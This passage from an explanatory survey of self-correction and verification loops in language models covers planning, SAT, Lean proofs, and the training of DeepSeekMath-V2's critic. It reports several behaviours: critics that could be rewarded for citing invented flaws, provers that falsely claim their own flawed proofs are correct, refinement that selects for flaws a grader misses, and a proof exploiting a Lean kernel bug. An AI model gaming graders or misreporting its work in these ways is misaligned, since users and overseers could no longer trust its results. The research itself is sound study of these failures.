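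A newer model was therefore not enough to produce the large gain. The formal description and the step-by-step reasoning both helped, and the reasoning helped more when the description was formal. The full method, which also included an explicit procedure for checking each action and 16 worked examples for writing plans, improved results further.

The gains also depended on the model, since a good procedure can't help much if the model makes mistakes in following it. With the same kind of action-by-action criticism, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model with 27 billion weights, did not improve in Blocksworld and improved only modestly in Logistics.

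Voting added about five points, presumably because the critic's errors varied between runs. Two votes did as well as five, probably because a tie counted as a rejection, so one rejection out of two was enough to send the plan back. This rule suits a critic that errs mainly by accepting too many plans.

The newer study did not include graph colouring, where GPT-4's self-criticism did the most damage, so it doesn't show whether checking each link would have prevented that. It also compares self-criticism with a single plan, not with parallel sampling given the same number of calls. Some of its starting scores were very low. In Movie, a small planning domain, Gemini's accuracy rose from 3.8% to 100%, but another model had already scored 100% there in earlier work without any criticism, so Gemini's first prompt probably led to a score far below what it could achieve.

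### Satisfying every clause

Another standard test is SAT, short for satisfiability. A SAT problem lists clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and the solver must make every variable true or false so that each clause holds. In 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, every clause has three such conditions. To check a solution, a critic only needs to confirm that each clause has at least one condition that holds.

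A failed clause also narrows down which values to change. If $x_1$ is false, $x_2$ is true and $x_3$ is false, the clause above fails, and every correct solution differs from the attempt in at least one of those three values. Changing one of them at random therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of moving the attempt closer to any given correct solution. A solver that starts again doesn't use this information.

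*Learning to Self-Correct through Chain-of-Thought Verification*, a 2025 workshop paper, used reinforcement learning to train a model to check its first answer to a 3-SAT problem in written steps and then give a new answer based on that check. The model was trained for only one correction, but it kept improving at test time when the researchers repeated the process over many rounds. After $k$ rounds, it had solved a larger share of problems than pass@$k$, the share for which at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct.

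Pass@$k$ is a demanding comparison because it assumes a critic that always finds the correct attempt. GPT-4 scored below pass@$k$ in graph colouring, even with accurate feedback. The 3-SAT model beat pass@$k$ using only its own checks, so revision must have reached solutions that sampling missed. The paper found that strong written evaluations were essential to this result. However, a round with a written check may take more compute than a plain attempt.

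Even very small models can learn to check their own solutions to structured problems. *Self-Verifying Reflection* (2025) trained models with only a few million weights on Sudoku and multiplication, and self-verification improved their results. Reinforcement learning made the models reflect more often but did not reliably reduce their checking errors.

Newer general-purpose models can benefit from reviewing their own answers, even without special training. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, from June 2026, gave five models 234 solvable SAT problems and then one chance to review each answer. The review prompt told the model to go through the clauses one by one. All results are percentages.

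| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 58 | 0.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 68 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Claude Haiku kept all 177 of its correct answers and repaired 42 of its 57 wrong ones. A model that simply solved each problem again would probably have lost some of its correct answers, so Haiku must have been able to tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained three points from 97%, and spoiling even a small share of its correct answers would have cancelled that gain. The experiment didn't include a second attempt of the same length without a check, so some of the repairs may have come from the extra reasoning.

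The paper also tested 23 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Two strong models rated how easy the answers to each kind were to check, and accuracy tended to improve more with review on tasks with higher ratings (rank correlation 0.65). Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations, where there are no explicit rules to apply. The rating was only a rough guide, though, because the largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, which had a below-average rating. In these puzzles, the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues.

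### Invented rules in reasoning models

Reasoning models can also invent links between points in a graph. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, asked six families of these models to colour eight-point graphs with four colours or report that no valid colouring existed. Most of the errors were false claims that a colourable graph could not be coloured. On problems that had a solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet erred more than 10% of the time when the problem was described as a graph, and more than 20% when it was described as friends who refused to wear the same colour of shirt.

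Many errors came from links the model invented. In the mathematical version, DeepSeek-R1 wrongly reported 39 times that there was no solution, and in 33 of those cases the claim would have been true if the invented links had existed. This pattern fitted only 17 of 143 errors by Grok 3 Mini at low effort. A critic that misremembers the problem can check every rule carefully and still reject a correct solution. Copying the relevant rule from the original problem before applying it, as in the planning prompt, could guard against this.

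More reasoning also helped. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the mathematical version, and two and five errors, respectively, on the version about friends. GPT-4's 95.8% false rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to later models, although these networks were small and the models were solving the problem, with no separate critic.

### Planning by newer models

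Language models have also improved at planning. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new problems and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. In results added in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 within 30 minutes per problem. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, while many earlier tests used at most five.

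When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It often recognised the domain anyway, for instance by noticing that a disguised puzzle involved pushing boxes on a grid. But in the four domains it never recognised, it failed only seven of the 141 problems it had solved with the original names. This weakens the argument that models plan only by retrieving familiar text. These models had no tools or separate critic, so any checking happened in their own reasoning. The scores don't show how many problems they solved by catching errors.

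A sound verifier can still help a lot. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, March 2026) tested models on logic puzzles such as Sudoku. In one condition, a model had to submit the whole solution at once. In the other, it could make moves, run a checking program, and correct its mistakes. Even on a half-finished board, the checker reported which rule was broken and which cells were involved. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in one go and 56.0% of the same puzzles with the checker. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles in one go and 30.0% of a smaller set with the checker. With extended reasoning, it solved 28.6% in one go, and the checker added only 4.8 percentage points.

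The interactive condition gave models feedback, but it also let them work in small steps and use much more computation, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A typical attempt took 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221. With no reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 30 puzzles it tried with the checker, so precise feedback alone was not enough. The large gain at high effort suggests that even strong reasoning models missed some of their own errors on puzzles this hard when they worked without the checker.

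*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., October 2026) found no clear benefit from elaborate prompting over a direct request. The study gave four models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden formal version. The elaborate prompting strategies used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request. Some raised accuracy by up to 20 points for some models, but none of these gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

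The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote a complete plan in advance, but no set-up solved more than 40% when the model acted step by step. In principle, acting step by step should be no harder, since a model could write the whole plan first and then carry it out. An impossible action ended the attempt, so a model had to find its mistake before acting. Models could inspect the current state at any time, but they changed it far more often than they inspected it. Agents with a critic or a memory of earlier reflections did no better than a simpler agent.

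Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the models also almost never gave up on solvable tasks, so they were strongly biased towards assuming that a plan existed. Checking a plan action by action can't correct this bias because, as with a network that can't be coloured, showing that one candidate fails doesn't show that they all do. A loop that can only revise the plan will continue until its budget runs out.

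## Formal mathematics: proofs checked by a computer

In formal mathematics, a person or a language model writes a proof in a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step, such as Lean, which many language-model provers use. When Lean checks each attempt in a refinement loop, its verdicts are sound, as were those of the programs that checked the puzzles. Progress depends on how well the model uses Lean's error messages and when it abandons an approach. The value of the result depends on whether the theorem in the file is the one its author meant to prove.

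### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. The proof is usually a list of tactics, which are commands such as "split into two cases" or "finish by linear arithmetic". At each step, Lean tracks the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and the facts available for proving it. The tactics build a complete record of the argument in basic logical steps. A small program called the kernel checks that record, so a faulty tactic can't make a false theorem pass.

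An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof with the placeholder `sorry`. The file still compiles with only a warning, so a loop that stops at the first file without errors could accept a theorem whose proof is unfinished or missing. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool that returns 0 for a clean result, 1 for an error and 2 for a warning, and it accepts a proof with code 2 only if the file contains no `sorry`.

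The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. The flaw could be reached only through low-level commands that bypass Lean's usual checks, so it only slightly qualifies the claim that the kernel is sound. Running current versions of two independent checkers reduces the risk further.

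### A failed proof and its repair

Suppose a model has to prove that if $x$ is a real number and $x^2=9$, then $x=3$ or $x=-3$. Its first attempt might be:

```lean
theorem roots (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 9) : x = 3 ∨ x = -3 := by
  left
  linarith
```

The first line is the statement, which names the assumption `h`. The symbol `∨` means "or". The tactic `left` sets the goal to the first option, $x=3$, and `linarith` is meant to prove this by linear arithmetic. Lean marks `linarith` with an error.

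*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated system for formalising textbooks, represents each of Lean's diagnostics as a triple $(r, \kappa, \mu)$, where $r$ is the range of text it applies to, $\kappa$ is its severity (error, warning or information) and $\mu$ is the message. When a file compiles but contains a gap, the system can also request the goal at the gap and the facts available there. In the example, $r$ is the last line, $\kappa$ is "error", and $\mu$ reports that `linarith` failed to find a contradiction. Lean also displays what the tactic was working with. To prove $x=3$, `linarith` first tries to rule out $x<3$, so it was looking for a contradiction between $x^2=9$ and $x<3$.

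No contradiction exists, because $x=-3$ satisfies both. A model that notices this can tell that no tactic will work on the last line and that the mistake was `left`, which Lean accepted. A model that reads only the message might spend many rounds replacing `linarith` with stronger tactics. A successful repair postpones the choice until it has separated the two cases:

```lean
theorem roots (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 9) : x = 3 ∨ x = -3 := by
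  have h2 : (x - 3) * (x + 3) = 0 := by linear_combination h
  rcases mul_eq_zero.mp h2 with h3 | h3
  · left; linarith
  · right; linarith
```

The new proof factors the equation, uses the fact that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and proves $x=3$ in one case and $x=-3$ in the other.

### What an error message leaves out

The step `left` was logically valid, since a proof of $x=3$ would have proved the theorem, but it led to a goal that is false in general. This can't happen in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 improved far more when told its first error than when told only whether its plan was correct. Valid opening moves there never make the goal unreachable, because any arrangement of blocks can be turned into any other. In Lean, the lines before the first error may all be valid and still lead to a dead end. The error shows where the proof fails to compile, but not whether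 the approach can succeed.

Lean can also reject a proof whose mathematics is fine. Breen and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a specialised Lean model released in April 2025, used the name of a lemma that Mathlib, Lean's main library, had deprecated eight weeks earlier. Once the library drops the old name, any proof that uses it will fail, even if the reasoning is sound. Ax-Prover therefore gives general-purpose models tools for searching recent versions of Mathlib. A renamed lemma and a hopeless strategy need different fixes, but both produce errors, so the model has to work out which problem it has.

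### Which failed proofs are worth repairing

In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving*, Liu, Yu and He (2026) tested how much the starting draft matters. They ran five refinement loops from each of ten wrong proofs of one theorem, with Lean's error messages as feedback and a limit of 32 rounds. The loops usually repaired four of the proofs within a few rounds, but rarely repaired two others within the limit.

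Loops that began with the same wrong proof also diverged, with some quickly reaching a correct proof and others moving further from one. Across nine theorems, the number of rounds needed had an average standard deviation of 3.36 between starting proofs and 2.41 between repeated runs from the same proof. The starting proof mattered more on average, but luck mattered nearly as much, and it mattered more on two theorems. In terms of the REVISE model, each draft has its own repair rate $u$, which is close to zero for some drafts, so using the whole budget on one draft is risky even with a perfect verifier.

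Liu and colleagues designed a search that can abandon a draft and start over. The general-purpose model GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 each write a proof. If both fail, GPT-5-mini picks the more promising one and the system refines it. After several revisions in a row without improvement, both models start again. The test theorems came from seven real Lean projects, whose proofs depend on definitions and lemmas specific to each project. The table omits a preliminary step in which simple automatic tactics solve the easiest theorems.

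| Method | Theorems proved (%) | Model calls per theorem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, fresh attempts | 49.8 | up to 32 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, fresh attempts | 51.7 | up to 32 |
| Both models with refinement and restarts | 60.7 | 20.7 on average |

Some of this gain comes from using two models, because pooling their fresh attempts beat either one alone. But on one project the pooled attempts levelled off at 50% after about 16 calls, while the search with refinement kept improving. This differs from graph colouring, where there was no sign that accurate feedback solved problems that fresh attempts could not. First attempts produced 40% of the successful proofs, refinement 30%, and automatic tactics 28%. Restarts directly produced fewer than 2%, but they also supplied new drafts for later refinement.

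The search also helped with a newer pair of models, GPT-5.4-mini and Goedel-Prover-V2, a Lean prover whose method includes self-correction. On a project about high-energy physics, independent attempts levelled off at 48% for GPT-5.4-mini and 44% for the version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with 8 billion weights, while the combined search passed 56%. The 44% does not measure how well Goedel-Prover-V2 corrects itself, because its baseline attempts were independent.

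### When to keep a revision

The refinement loop can stop once Lean accepts a proof. Until then, Lean rejects every draft, so its pass-or-fail result doesn't show whether a revision is closer to a correct proof than the draft before it. The usual loop keeps the newest version anyway, so a bad revision can lose useful work.

Liu and colleagues have GPT-5-mini compare the two drafts, along with their error messages, and keep the one it considers easier to finish. In runs that eventually succeeded, it rejected about half of the revisions. Of the successes that came directly after a comparison, 39.5% built on an older draft that the model had chosen to keep. These figures suggest that the newest draft is often worse, but they depend partly on the model's own judgment of the drafts. When the researchers replaced its choices with random ones, the share of theorems proved fell only from 59.3% to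 57.2%. They didn't test the common rule of always accepting the newest draft, so it remains unclear how much that rule hurts performance.

M2F leaves the decision to Lean. Let $E$ be the number of errors in a file and $H$ the number of `sorry` gaps. When the system fills in proofs, it keeps an edit only if

$$E' < E \quad\text{or}\quad (E' = E \ \text{and}\ H' < H),$$

where $E'$ and $H'$ are the counts after the edit. Otherwise it restores the old file. M2F first writes all the statements with gaps for their proofs and edits them until the project compiles. It then freezes the statements and fills the gaps. At that point $E=0$, so every edit it keeps must leave the file free of errors and with fewer gaps. In a file with five gaps, it would keep an edit that fills one, but undo an edit that fills two and introduces an error.

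This rule prevents backsliding without any judgement from a model, but it also rejects progress that makes the counts worse. Suppose an edit replaces one of the five gaps with a good outline that contains three smaller ones. The file now has seven gaps, so M2F would undo the edit. Ax-Prover builds its proofs this way. It writes a sketch in ordinary language, states each step in Lean with a `sorry`, and then fills the gaps in order. M2F's model can make a similar plan, but it has to submit enough of the finished proof at once to lower the count.

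In about three weeks, M2F turned 479 pages of mathematics, mostly from textbooks on real and convex analysis, into 153,853 lines of Lean with no gaps. The model could consult the written proofs in the sources. On FATE-H, a benchmark that supplies the formal statements, M2F proved 96% of the theorems, compared with 80% for Seed-Prover 1.5, a strong earlier system. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the two systems differ in many ways.

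A model can also ignore a verdict it has already received. Ax-Prover's main agent, the Prover, can compile its work at any time, yet it sometimes stops while errors remain, and it may also run out of steps. Breen and colleagues therefore added a Verifier, a separate agent that can read and compile the proof but can't edit it. If the Verifier finds an error or a `sorry`, a third agent sends the proof back with feedback. The Verifier ensures that the loop ends based on Lean's result rather than the Prover's judgment that it has finished, but it adds no mathematical knowledge.

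### What formal provers had achieved by late 2026

Liu and colleagues' experiments used small models at low reasoning effort, so their results provide little evidence about the best systems. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely autonomously for 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the project took 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long.

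Anthropic's companion document, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, adds that the proof contains no `sorry` and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Users need to check the axioms because an author can declare new ones, including one that assumes the theorem. Checking a proof this long also takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes how one attempt to compile the proof soon ran out of memory. A machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory was able to compile it.

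The same post discusses a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, produced by a system from the company Axiom, and OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. At this level, the validity of a formal proof is rarely in doubt, and establishing what it proves is harder.

### Matching the formal statement to the printed one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't check whether that statement is the one its author had in mind. Xena gives an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem as $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. This statement compiles, but it is false because in Lean 0 is a natural number, and $a=b=c=0$ gives $0+0=0$.

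That mistake would come to light as soon as someone tried to prove the statement. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the proof still goes through. Suppose a model formalises the problem $x^2=9$ like this:

```lean
theorem root (x : ℕ) (h : x ^ 2 = 9) : x = 3
```

The symbol `ℕ` restricts $x$ to the natural numbers, which exclude $-3$, so the theorem is true and Lean will accept a correct proof. The model would then have a verified proof for the incomplete answer "$x=3$". More rounds of refinement can't help, because Lean won't report an error.

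An expert can spot the wrong kind of number in a one-line statement, but research theorems depend on long chains of definitions. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena reports no known check of all the definitions for the unusual "sporadic" groups. According to Xena, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left out a real group, the theorem would probably have been false. The proof doesn't rule out definitions that let in too much, because they would make the theorem weaker but still provable.

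Xena estimates that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code doesn't attempt to prove the paper's main result, and notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think Lean had checked the proof of the whole conjecture.

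The comparison can take a lot of expertise, as it did for OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, a central problem in mathematical physics. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reviewed the formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim. They judged it "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, and wrote stronger tests of their own, which the submission passed. A proof checker could not have caught this weakness, because the weaker theorem had a valid proof.

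### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both had proofs in Lean. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, where trying every combination of true and false for $n$ variables takes up to $2^n$ attempts. The hypothesis states that for some constant $\delta > 0$, no algorithm can solve every case in time $2^{\delta n}$.

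OpenAI's model found a written refutation on October 16, and the Lean version followed a day later, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. Anthropic's model found its algorithm on the same day as OpenAI's. Both papers give a running time of

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The symbol $O$ leaves out a constant factor. As $n$ grows, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks to zero, so for every positive $\delta$ the exponent eventually drops below $\delta n$, which refutes the hypothesis.

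Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slower running time than its paper does. The exponent in the Lean theorem contains $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$. That expression still shrinks to zero relative to $\sqrt{\log n}$, so the Lean theorem also refutes the hypothesis, but it does not establish the paper's exact bound. With logarithms to base 2 and no constant factors, the paper's exponent stays below $n$ once $n$ exceeds $2^{16}$, or 65,536, while the Lean theorem's exponent does so only once $n$ exceeds $2^{65{,}536}$.

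Anthropic's Lean file states the main theorem of the company's paper for a theoretical model of a computer. Anthropic reports that AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and models compared it with the printed proof. According to the accompanying notes, no machine checks whether the file matches the paper. Anthropic kept the file with the statement short so that a reader could compare the two.

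Such a project combines two checks. Lean is a sound verifier for the proof, but comparing the formal statement with the paper is a judgement about language, and a model can accept a statement that doesn't match. If the model that wrote the formal statement misread a definition, another instance checking it might misread the definition in the same way.

Volunteers have since added their own checks. Novaknown reports that Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand, though without comparing them with the papers. The papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer, while both Lean proofs count steps on a more theoretical machine. On November 6, Carlos Toledo reported checks that connect the two models, written by Claude agents and partly in prose. Toledo also points out that people still have to check by reading, rather than by proof, whether the Lean definition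 of the hypothesis matches the textbook one.

### When the formal proof departs from the written one

Even if the formal statement matches the written one, the formal proof may use a different argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that are both often called "autoformalisation". In the first, a model receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. It can do this by changing the argument, so its success doesn't show that the written proof was right. The second task is much harder, because the model must translate every definition and step faithfully.

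Suppose a written solution to $x^2=9$ takes the square root of both sides to get $x=3$, then adds $x=-3$ "by symmetry". When a model translates this solution into Lean, the square-root step may fail to compile, and the model may factor the equation instead. Lean accepts the factoring proof, and the theorem is true. But the written solution still contains the faulty step, and nothing in this process prompts the model to correct it.

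Bastounis and colleagues report a mismatch of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They find that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so a reader can't rely on Lean's check when judging the written argument. The mismatch doesn't undermine the formal proof of the theorem in the file.

They also prove that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. Their measure, the Solvability Complexity Index, ranks problems by how many successive limits a computation needs to reach the answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, needs one limit, while resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose can need arbitrarily many. This is a worst-case result over all possible texts, so it rules out a translator that is always faithful but not one that handles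 most papers correctly.

The written argument matters because mathematicians use it to understand why a theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so an appeal to authority, since the reader has not worked through the reasoning. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* likewise describes the company's October manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

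Formalising a written argument can improve it when someone follows the translation closely. Breen and colleagues describe a cryptography researcher who used Ax-Prover to formalise a recent result about matrices. In two days of work on a laptop, they produced a Lean proof and found a subtle gap in the original argument. The researcher could see where the written reasoning failed to carry over, information that is lost when a loop keeps only the final proof.

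## Proofs written in ordinary language

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols, and no program can check such a proof, so the critic in a refinement loop has to be a person or a language model. Checking only the conclusion isn't enough. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same step fails for almost any other fraction. When a problem asks for a proof of a given statement, the conclusion is known from the start, and the critic has only the argument to judge.

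A single gap can also invalidate a long proof. If each step of a 50-step proof has a 99% chance of being sound, and errors are independent, the whole proof has only about a 60% chance of being sound. After its model attempted ten research problems in February 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

A model that writes good proofs may still grade them poorly. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists grading results for the version of Google's Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. When it graded other proofs, it chose the correct score band out of four only 50.2% of the time.

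### Training a critic to report real flaws

In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write and judge proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that models trained only to reach correct final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws.

They trained the critic first. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scored 0. The critic had to list a proof's flaws and then give its own score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the critic's was $s'$, the critic's reward was

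$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|.$$

A critic can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and an expert scored it 0. If the critic misses the division and objects to a valid step instead, it still gets the full reward as long as it also gives 0. Its feedback is useless, because in a refinement loop the solver would rewrite the valid step and keep the real error. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it correctly rejected a graph colouring but cited clashes that didn't exist.

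To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that judges the critic's analysis. It checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score. Experts first graded a set of analyses to provide its training data. The critic's reward then became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the reply follows the required layout and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the three parts are multiplied, a correct score supported only by invented flaws can earn nothing. The average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and this measurement, so the critic may partly have learned what the meta-verifier likes.

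Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar reward for a small Qwen3 critic, using GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and found that the reward had little effect on refinement. This is only weak evidence against the method for proofs, because their problems had final answers and GPT-5.2 had not been trained as a meta-verifier.

Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The critic analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every analysis that reported a flaw. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine flaw, the proof received a 1. This process replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. If every analysis missed a flaw, however, the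 proof would have wrongly received a 1, and the next critic would have been trained to accept that flaw.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

When the proof-writing model had to judge its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the separate critic easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made self-assessment part of its training. Each response contained a proof and an assessment of that proof. Let $s$ be the critic's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the model gave itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's grade for the assessment. For a response in the right format, the reward was

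$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

The table shows the reward when the meta-verifier gives the assessment full marks ($m=1$).

| Critic's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The model earns a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and a much higher one for fixing it, so it has a reason to look for errors before it answers. But if the critic misses a fatal flaw, the model earns full marks both for a wrong proof and for claiming that the proof is right.

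### Eight attempts and 64 checks

DeepSeekMath-V2 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one attempt, and on hard problems it may run out of room to fix the flaws it finds. In sequential refinement, the model is given its previous proof and its own assessment of it, and writes a new version. It stops when it gives itself a perfect score or has made eight attempts. Shao and colleagues tested this on problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist, with 32 separate refinement loops per problem. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit was raised from one attempt to eight. The proofs that the model scored highest were also much better than average.

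However, the system's own critic scored every proof in this test, by majority vote over 32 analyses, and training had rewarded the model for getting high scores from critics of the same kind. The scores could have risen because the proofs became sounder, because their flaws became harder for this critic to detect, or both.

For the hardest problems, the researchers ran a much larger search:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times.
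2. The system keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferably ones that report flaws.
3. The model writes one new proof for each pair, and these join the pool.
4. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

If each check has a 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, and the checks are independent, all 64 miss it only about 4% of the time. But a critic that wrongly objects in just 1% of checks would reject a correct proof 47% of the time. The rule is therefore practical only if the critic almost never invents flaws, and it doesn't help with flaws the critic always misses.

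This time, experts graded the results. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students where the top human score was 90. It also fully solved four of the six problems at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and part of another. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. These results are much stronger evidence that the critic works than the refinement curve is. They don't show how much revision contributed, because the search also sampled many proofs in parallel. Dang and colleagues estimate that the full search could cost $3,000 per problem.

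*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses a similar rule for Nvidia's Nemotron models. The system accepts a proof only if at least 60 of 64 checks return a readable score and all the readable scores are perfect. A separate jury of models then grades the accepted proofs, which is a more independent test than scoring them with the system's own critic.

Systems also need a rule for missing verdicts. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a panel of three critics that reviewed a false claim to have solved a problem. Two found real faults. The third returned a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection, so the rejection appeared unanimous.

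### Settling on a plausible wrong proof

A pipeline by Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had already solved five problems from IMO 2025 in July of that year, using general-purpose models with no special training. A solver wrote a proof, a grader listed its flaws, and the solver revised it, for about 20 rounds. The grader had to approve a proof five times in a row. A hard problem could take up to 100 runs of the whole process.

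The grader did much worse on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, 30 olympiad-style problems assembled by Google DeepMind. On 28 of them, the pipeline returned a proof that its grader had given full marks five times. The benchmark's automatic grader, which was given a reference solution, marked most of these proofs as completely wrong. Human experts gave the pipeline 24% of the available marks.

Dang and colleagues call this outcome a "cognitive well", in which refinement settles on a wrong proof that is consistent enough for both the solver and the grader to treat its fatal flaws as minor slips. They suggest that the refinement loop causes this, because repeated revision selects for flaws the grader overlooks.

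They also found a false acceptance with a simpler cause. The solution had to find every function satisfying a given condition. It proved two partial results, then included the statement "I have been unable to rigorously prove this final step." Dang and colleagues attribute the acceptance to a logical loophole in the grader's instructions. Presumably the grader looked for false statements and found none, because the solution was openly incomplete. An automatic grader found no other false acceptances in this single run of the pipeline, though it doesn't catch all of them.

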